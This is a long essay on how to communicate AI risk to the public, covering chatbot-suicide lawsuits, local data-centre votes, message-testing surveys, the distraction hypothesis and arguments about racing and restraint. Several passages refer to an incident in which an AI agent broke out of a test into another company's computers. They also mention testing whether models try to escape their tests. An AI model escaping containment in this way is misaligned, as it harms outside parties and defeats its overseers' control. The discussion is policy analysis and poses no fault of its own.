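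The other idea is the self-reference effect, which is why they think warnings need a personal connection. Parents can imagine losing a child, and most adults remember feeling lonely as a teenager. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 52% of parents worried about their children becoming friends with an AI, and 69% worried about their children having a romantic relationship with one. The survey predates the Raine lawsuit, so the story reached parents who were already uneasy.

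Trippenbach and colleagues report that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news of the suicides spread. The one-sentence statement on extinction had produced no such rise in searches. The timing suggests that the deaths led some people to look for a remedy, although searching takes little effort and may reflect curiosity rather than support for regulation.

#### How common the harm is

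Availability makes the story persuasive but also easy to exaggerate. Thirty-three lawsuits are not 33 proven cases, and even a proven case is little evidence of how often such harm occurs.

If someone talked to a chatbot about their despair before dying by suicide, the existence of those conversations doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to the death, though what it said in them might. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the average rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of those people would have talked to it about their despair.

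The lawsuits could also understate the problem, since many families never see the conversations. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which comes to about 1.2 million people a week. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT helped and how many it harmed. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't confide in chatbots.

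A communicator can still tell Adam's story, as long as they say that his parents' claims are allegations and don't imply that his case is typical. The argument for a safety rule doesn't depend on such deaths being common. Parents expect a cot manufacturer to fix a dangerous design after a handful of deaths, even though they know most cots are safe.

### Data centres

Local votes on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI models run, are rare evidence in this debate of what people did rather than what they told a pollster. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one.

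The measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) varied a good deal. Ohio had 21. Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory, and a Wisconsin community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial projects, including data centres.

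Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters across the measures opposed data centre development. This figure can't be applied to Americans in general, because the towns weren't randomly chosen. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and people don't usually collect signatures unless something nearby bothers them. The signatures also show that some residents cared enough to spend weeks getting the question onto the ballot, which takes far more effort than ticking a box when already voting for a senator.

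National polls also show widespread opposition to local data centres, though the level depends on the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March Gallup poll in which 71% opposed a local data centre, well above the 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports only 49% opposition over almost the same weeks. The Annenberg survey let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

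#### What voters objected to

Few people seem to have been voting against AI itself. When Gallup asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons in an open-ended question in April, half mentioned resource use, most often water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser with the group Black Voters Matter in Florida, as saying that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on doors. For some Black communities, the issue is also part of a much older fight over who has to live next to polluting industry.

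The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 American adults, found the same pattern. The words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment". But when the researchers listed five possible influences on people's views, including AI development, close to 80% said all five had played a part. So concern about AI may add to the opposition, but it isn't what people think of first.

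The survey also asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted at least $1 million. Hypothetical prices are unreliable, and someone who fears AI might take the money because a single data centre makes little difference to the danger. Still, the answers suggest that a company could buy off much of the opposition without changing anything about its AI. It could also build its own power supply and use less water. The argument that autonomous weapons make too many mistakes has the same weakness, because developers could answer it by making the weapons more accurate.

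#### An experiment on AI and the environment

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how reading about AI's electricity use affects people's other views of AI. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a negative text, a positive text or nothing. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The positive one explained how AI could reduce energy use in buildings. Whether the information was attributed to a scientist or to the news media made almost no difference.

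Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer, compared with people who had read nothing.

| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
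| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Will you use chatbots more in future? | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs far more than it changed support for rules. Most people already favoured stricter rules, with an average of about 42 among those who had read nothing, so support had less room to rise. The effect on support is also less certain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in that direction. In a two-sided test, the effect would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

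People who had read only about electricity and emissions also became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. For anyone who wants an entry point, this effect is more interesting than the one on views of the environment, though it was only about a third as large. Worry about one harm may spread to others. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just learned that AI makes climate change worse has a good reason to think it is worse for humanity, even without having thought about loss of control.

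The Annenberg survey found no such spread outside the laboratory either. As opposition to local data centres grew, people's expectations of AI hardly changed, and the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at about two-thirds. People who used AI a lot thought better of its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed data centres nearly as often. Both results can be right, because the experiment measured opinions minutes after people had read a text, while the survey followed opinions over months, the timescale that matters more for a campaign.

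### Where the remedies stop

People encounter everyday harms through things they already know, like their electricity bill or their child's phone. Messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about extinction in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who hope that concern about such harms will create demand for broader rules. But a parent who wins parental controls, or a town that keeps out a data centre, may reasonably consider the problem solved.

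Comparing two laws that California passed in autumn 2025 shows how much one kind of remedy contributes to the other. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and SB 53 covers frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. The table gives their main provisions as Newsom signed them.

| | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | SB 53 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
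| Harm it targets | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content for minors | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
| What the company must publish | Its procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide | Its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk |
| What it must report | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
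| Who can enforce it | Injured users, who can sue | The state attorney general |

Both laws make a company write down a safety procedure, publish it and report to the state. Officials who learn from chatbot companies how to tell a working procedure from one that exists only on paper could use that skill on the frontier reports. But the chatbot reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and the frontier reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, so the two groups of officials may never meet.

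The bigger difference is when the duties begin. SB 243 applies once somebody starts talking to a chatbot, while parts of SB 53 also cover models that a company uses only internally, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, with no member of the public in the conversation, so a law on companion chatbots could not have prevented it however strict its age limits were. (Even SB 53 might not have required a report, since it generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or gets hurt.)

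California also didn't need to pass the chatbot law, SB 243, first. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before it. Hawley's record is similarly inconclusive. He held the hearing on chatbots and children in September 2025, and later that month introduced a bill to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. That order suggests he moved from near harms to distant ones, but he had already proposed licensing for advanced AI in 2023, before either boy died.

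The lawsuits may contribute more than the statute. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Garcia to proceed with claims that Character.AI was a defective product. If courts come to treat AI as a product, people harmed in other ways could sue on the same grounds, and companies would have a financial reason to test their systems before release. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents that show what a company knew about a danger. But liability makes companies pay only after the harm is done, so it gives little protection against a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and none against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

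McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies also want to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A campaign that asks only for "a chatbot law" could end up with one that contains those exemptions.

Local bans on data centres could affect frontier AI because training the largest models takes enormous computing power. A 25-megawatt limit would keep the biggest facilities out of a town, but a developer can build in the next town or another country, so a local ban mostly changes where the computers go. Statewide measures are harder to avoid, and Annenberg reports that New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres. Even these pauses would slow AI only if enough other places adopted them, and they could end once the state had dealt with the pressure on its electricity grid.

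A communicator who opens with chatbot harms to children and wants to build support for frontier safety has to choose carefully which policy to ask for. Parental controls don't change how a company tests its models. A rule that requires outside experts to test a model before release, and lets them delay it, could protect a lonely teenager from a chatbot that encourages suicide. The same experts could also check whether the model tries to escape its tests.

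## Comparing the framings directly and combining them

If one study finds that a message about jobs worries people, and another finds that a message about extinction does, we can't tell which message is better, because the studies asked different people different questions at different times. A fair comparison has to test both messages in the same study.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

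### How the test worked

When people rate 18 messages from 1 to 10, many will give most of them an 8 or a 9. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids this by making people choose between messages. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions.

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,500 times across all 1,063 people.

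The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose people saw a message 3,500 times and chose it as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero.

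A MaxDiff score only shows how a message compares with the others on the list. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores average zero no matter what people think of them. Some would score above zero even if all 18 were useless, and some would score below it even if all 18 were excellent.

### Which themes came out ahead

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so the choice of wording probably matters less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as worst, and extinction scored lowest.

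The mental health theme performed poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two mental health messages averaged zero, so without that message the theme would have looked average.

The results also varied by age, sex and vote.

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Extinction ranked fourth out of six |
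| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Strongest response to children and jobs, and more receptive to weapons of mass destruction |
| Women | More receptive to messages about children |
| People without children | Children still ranked second |
| Trump voters | More receptive to weapons of mass destruction |

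Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that extinction did worst "across all demographics". In their breakdown, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but not for the youngest adults. That exception could matter to someone who campaigns at universities, although a sample of this size probably includes little more than a hundred people aged 18 to 24.

### What the ranking leaves open

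The test had no control group that saw no messages, so nobody knows whether any of the 18 made people more willing to act. It may be that none did, including the top-ranked message about jobs, or that all did, including the bottom-ranked one about extinction. The second possibility would fit the before-and-after studies in which people became more worried about extinction after hearing the argument.

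Respondents also had to predict their own behaviour, and people can say that a message would make them sign a petition without ever signing one. Trippenbach and colleagues could have offered a real petition and counted the signatures.

Showing each message many times keeps random error small, but it doesn't make up for having so few messages per theme. The therapist message shows how far one bad line can pull down an average of three. Three particular sentences about extinction did badly, and a better writer might have produced better ones. The messages were also of similar length, which is fair when comparing slogans. But everybody already understands what it means to lose a job, while the danger from superintelligence takes some explaining, so a short format probably hurts extinction more than a 10-minute video would.

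The MaxDiff results also depend on which themes the test included. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most, but the MaxDiff test included none of these. It also left out autonomous weapons, so it compares everyday harms with extinction but doesn't test the military framing.

Who wrote the messages also matters. The researchers, two of them from the Seismic Foundation, argue in the same paper that campaigns should begin with everyday concerns. People tend to write better slogans for arguments they think will work, so the researchers may have written weaker extinction messages without meaning to. It would be useful to repeat the test with extinction messages written by ControlAI.

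Finally, the test took place before the war with Iran, the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Warnings about AI systems escaping control may sound less far-fetched now.

Researchers have run a controlled experiment on the winning theme, jobs, but it tested only the effect of timing. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, randomly assigned Americans to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read nothing about timing. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the breakthrough was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. So even if jobs are the best opening topic, saying that the losses will come soon may add little. Views may have changed since 2024, as more people have used AI at work.

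### A newer test, with a real incident

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies.

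In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

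The incident probably helped, but the researchers also changed other things between rounds. They replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and they acknowledged in the script that the danger sounds like science fiction. The second round had no comparison group that heard the old script, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear the script with the incident or the script with the three chief executives, and keep everything else the same.

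Even so, the first round suggests that opening with everyday harms isn't enough. That script opened with them, and conservatives still didn't believe the part about catastrophe.

### What campaigns advertised in 2026

Political campaigns spend a lot of money testing messages privately, so their advertisements are indirect evidence of which ones did well.

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats spent $140 million of that and Republicans $28 million. Nearly all the ads were negative, and the company that tracked them found none that made an openly positive case for data centres. Greenwood (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads on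 the subject by late September.

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) looked at ads in 136 races for Congress and governor. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates talked about protecting children, and a few warned of AI's dangers. The group, which campaigns against big technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads without strong evidence from their own testing.

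That is a reasonable argument, but candidates test whether an ad wins votes, not whether it makes people care about AI. Attacking an opponent for taking money from billionaires can win votes even if the audience learns nothing about the technology. The count could also have missed ads about human extinction, because the researchers searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "online safety" and would not have found an ad that used none of their search terms.

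The groups with the most money to spend on AI as an issue often avoided mentioning it in their ads. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns by super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Some of these groups oppose strict AI regulation and received money from OpenAI's president and his wife. Others support safety rules and received money from Anthropic. Both sides ran ads that never mentioned AI and instead praised one candidate for fighting Trump's movement and another for belonging to it.

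When the pro-safety network did talk about technology, it started with everyday concerns. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the first ad from Public First Action, in Tennessee, supported a Republican senator's bills on children's online safety and a national framework for AI. The non-profit Center for Humane Technology likewise emphasised jobs, energy bills and children in its guide for candidates, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*.

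So professional campaigners mostly made the choice that the MaxDiff ranking supports. They may have had good evidence for it or copied each other.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics object instead that the extinction framing works too well, and takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that speculation about future AI diverts attention from harms already demonstrated, which suits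 the companies responsible.

Critics of the extinction framing make several claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that the danger of extinction is too speculative to deserve serious discussion. Another is that hearing about it makes the public care less about present harms. A third is that talking about extinction benefits AI companies, for example by leading politicians to neglect rules that would cost those companies money now.

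The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the claim about speculation in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He points to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

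For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of AI killing all 8 billion people would mean 800 expected deaths. In September, Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10%, which is at least a million times higher than 1 in 10 million. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Price's limit.

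An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, and says we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he doesn't think the objection applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. He also denies that critics can demand equally strong evidence from both sides, since wrongly dismissing the danger would do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

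I find this convincing as a reason not to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't settle whether talking about extinction distracts the public. A danger can deserve attention and still draw it away from other dangers. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both, which is a good question, but people might find caring about both difficult.

### Testing for distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in three survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

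In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content rather than tone. All four groups then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

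If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between those two groups.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
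| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
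| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.28 is what you would get if 28 in every 100 people answered one point higher and the rest didn't change their answers. So the headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, but only a little.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still pass that threshold by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjustment compensates by making the threshold harder to reach.

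Only the May result on impact supports the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. This is plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less important right after you have read about the end of humanity. But in June, with more people, the difference was small and went the other way. The June result should also be more reliable because each person rated all the statements about present harms, while in May each person rated only one, chosen at random. The May result was probably a fluke, but a small effect of this kind remains possible.

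Six of the seven differences for present harms were positive, though only one was significant. If anything, hearing about one danger of AI seems to make people slightly more worried about another.

The experiments are weaker evidence about other ways distraction could happen. Participants could rate two dangers highly without giving up anything to worry about extinction, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. They also answered straight after reading a few headlines, while the concern in *Nature* was about a public debate that goes on for years. The results can't show whether politicians neglect present harms, or whether companies benefit when they do. Hoes is cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense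 of present ones.

That press release also slightly overstates the finding by saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. People rated existential risks as less likely than present ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both kinds about equally. Because the scale stops at 10, someone who gives job losses an 8 can't record a view that extinction would be a thousand times worse.

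Communicators who believe AI could cause extinction can therefore say so with little risk of making people indifferent to present harms. They still need to work out how to fit both into one message.

### Beginning near and widening

The most popular way to combine them is to open with a harm that people already recognise and then lead them to the larger danger. For example:

> Parents are suing OpenAI over what its chatbot said to their children. In July, one of its agents broke out of a test and into another company's computers. A more capable system could escape permanently, so the law should require outside experts to test these systems before release.

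Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this approach, as does *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who thinks safety rules need organised public support to survive industry lobbying. Both recommendations depend on some spillover from near harms to distant ones, which could happen in at least three ways.

- **Concern spreads.** A person who worries about chatbots and children starts to worry about AI in general.
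- **Groups join forces.** Parents, workers and people who live near data centres each want something different, but politicians hear all of them complaining about AI.
- **Rules turn out to be useful for more than one thing.** A law that requires safety tests because of teenage suicides also creates testers who can look for other dangers.

Trippenbach and colleagues rely mainly on the last two. They compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They wisely say that the comparison is not a prediction, since they picked a case where the separate worries did come together, and many other sets of complaints presumably never did.

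There is some evidence that voters already see AI as part of a larger problem of elite power, rather than one of loss of control. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that voters see the cost of living and AI as one threat, in which a system rigged for the elite uses new technology against everyone else. In a survey described in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements with the most net agreement from voters was that AI works against the working man and serves to install a rich and powerful elite. Someone with this view could easily conclude that the solution is to tax the companies or break them up. To connect it to extinction risk, a speaker also has to explain why the elite might lose control of AI.

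The evidence on whether concern spreads is mixed. It spread in the experiment on AI's electricity use, but not in the Annenberg surveys on data centres. The Engagious focus groups suggest that, for concern to spread, people need to see a connection between the near harm and the distant one. A real AI system that broke out of a test makes a rogue AI more believable in a way that a lost job doesn't.

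Concerned people could also settle for the first remedy they are offered. The best evidence on this comes from a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no special rules for AI, which 21% chose. When the alternative was to allow data centres with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the guardrails. The ban was worded the same way in both questions.

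This shows that many people who back a ban will accept guardrails instead, but it doesn't show that they will then stop caring. The guardrails offered included protections against extreme risks, so the people who switched accepted a remedy that covers more than water and electricity.

Researchers could test whether people become less concerned about AI once one harm has been addressed. They could tell a randomly chosen group that their state has just passed a strict law on chatbots and children, then ask everyone how important it is to test the most powerful AI systems. If the group told about the law considered testing less important, campaigners would have a reason to ask for the broader rule on testing first.

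They may not need concern to spread in order to get that rule. In the first round of Engagious focus groups, people supported all six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a way to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though people tend to agree with statements like that, so real support is probably lower. If a parent and a person who fears extinction both want safety tests, their different reasons hardly matter.

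The same poll found that 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI, while 21% preferred the ban. A parent who wants safer chatbots has no obvious reason to support a ban. Starting with everyday harms therefore looks like a good way to win support for testing, but it may not persuade people to support a ban.

### Presenting both at once

A communicator can instead name both dangers in the opening and give them a common cause:

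> AI companies can't reliably predict what their systems will do. That already puts children at risk, and with far more powerful systems it could put everyone at risk.

If a talk opens with only everyday harms, people who came to hear about children and chatbots may feel tricked when the subject changes to human extinction. Introducing both at the start avoids this, and it is also more honest about what the speaker is most worried about.

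Price and Gilardi both argue for dealing with present and future risks together, mostly for policy reasons. Price points out that good regulation has to cover both, and that decisions about AI today may limit people's choices later.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are encouraging, but each of their groups read about only one kind of outcome, so they didn't test this kind of combined message. Such a message could still fail. Listeners might remember only the more familiar half, or a hostile listener could attack whichever half is easier to mock and ignore the other. The common cause also has to be true of both examples. It fits a chatbot that gives a child advice its makers tried to prevent, but not a company that replaces its staff with software that works as intended. Jobs, the theme that did best in the MaxDiff test, is therefore one of the hardest to combine with extinction in this way.

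### Arguing that small harms add up

The two approaches above treat everyday harms and extinction as separate problems, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests that they may not be. Kasirzadeh's paper *Two types of AI existential risk*, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden one, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and worsen each other until society is too weak to recover from the next serious shock.

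A message based on this idea might go:

> No single harm from AI will end civilisation. But if nobody can tell what is real, young people can't find work and hackers keep shutting down hospitals, we may not be able to cope with the next war or pandemic.

Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose society faces one severe shock every decade, with a 1% chance of never recovering from each. Over five decades, the chance that it fails to recover from at least one is about 5%. Now suppose damage from AI doubles the danger each decade, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance over five decades rises to about 28%, although no single decade looks much worse than the one before.

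The result depends almost entirely on the doubling. If people repair the damage as they go, or if a scandal leads to better rules, the danger might not grow at all. Societies have adapted to many disruptive technologies, so someone who uses this argument has to go beyond listing harms and explain why AI would do damage faster than people can fix it.

The argument has an advantage over simply starting with present harms, because it doesn't use them just to get people interested in a larger danger. A law against AI scams directly reduces that danger, if only slightly. People who care mostly about bias or jobs can support it without feeling used.

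But a message about accumulating harms describes a different danger from the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a superintelligence could take over within weeks, stopping scams and fixing hiring programs beforehand would do little to prevent it. A listener could also conclude that a slow problem leaves plenty of time. For someone who mainly fears a sudden loss of control, the argument would therefore lead the audience towards the wrong remedy. None of the experiments described here tested a message about accumulation, so there is no evidence yet on whether people find it more believable than a takeover.

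## Arguments for and against restraint when rivals may not follow

Any message that asks for slower AI development faces the race argument, which says that one side must not slow down because a rival would take the lead. The rivals are usually countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a view on which a government, usually the American one, should try to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else, avoid rules that slow its own developers, and try to slow everyone else's. The view assumes, among other things, that another country is already racing or soon will be.

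### Who holds back, and on what terms

Unilateral restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping a dangerous activity without waiting for rivals to do the same. Conditional restraint is a promise to slow or stop if named rivals do so too. Companies and countries can do either.

| | Unilateral | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Company | In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in safety tests | Anthropic promises to match its rivals' precautions if all of them take strong ones |
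| Country | In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons | In 1963 the United States promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not |

An American AI company's closest competitors are other American companies. If one company stops, it loses customers and staff, but the United States can keep its lead over China. A national law would slow all American developers at once, so none would lose ground to another, but China might catch up. The objection that China may not follow is therefore serious when applied to national restraint and fairly weak when applied to restraint by a single company.

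The Trump administration seems to treat the two differently as well. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that after several AI executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science council, told the same executives to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

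Unlike countries, companies are subject to competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products and might cover an agreement to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Both can be right, because the law restricts agreements between companies but doesn't stop one from slowing down by itself.

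### The case for going first

A developer that stops can no longer cause a disaster itself, whatever anyone else does. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it paused some of its training in August 2026, saying that more capable models make even internal development and testing riskier. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a company can harm outsiders without releasing anything. But the danger may just move, because customers and researchers who leave a careful developer will probably go to its rivals, who can then build faster.

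Restraint may also ease the pressure on those rivals. A company that skips tests because a competitor is close behind has less reason to skip them once the competitor slows down. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, doubts that restraint has this effect. When OpenAI shelved its model, users promised to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson thinks the companies further back (Google, SpaceXAI and Meta) have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

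Going first also makes a call for agreement more believable. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and a company that has already given something up is harder to accuse of hidden motives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". A negotiator might reply that whoever makes concessions without getting anything in return has less left to trade. An American offer to pause is worth more to China if the United States hasn't already paused.

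The last argument is moral. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought George could be right to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" can rest on the same idea, since it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives even if a competitor would do it too. But George's refusal might lead to worse weapons. If a careful developer's refusal makes a catastrophe more likely, it keeps its own conscience clean by putting other people at greater risk.

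### The case against

The most common objection to restraint is that a less careful rival would take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because "China will overlap us".

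This argument works only for a developer that is more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably think they are. A Chinese official could also use it, pointing out that American companies' agents keep breaking into other people's computers. If both sides are wrong about their own caution, acting on the argument means they both speed up without making anyone safer.

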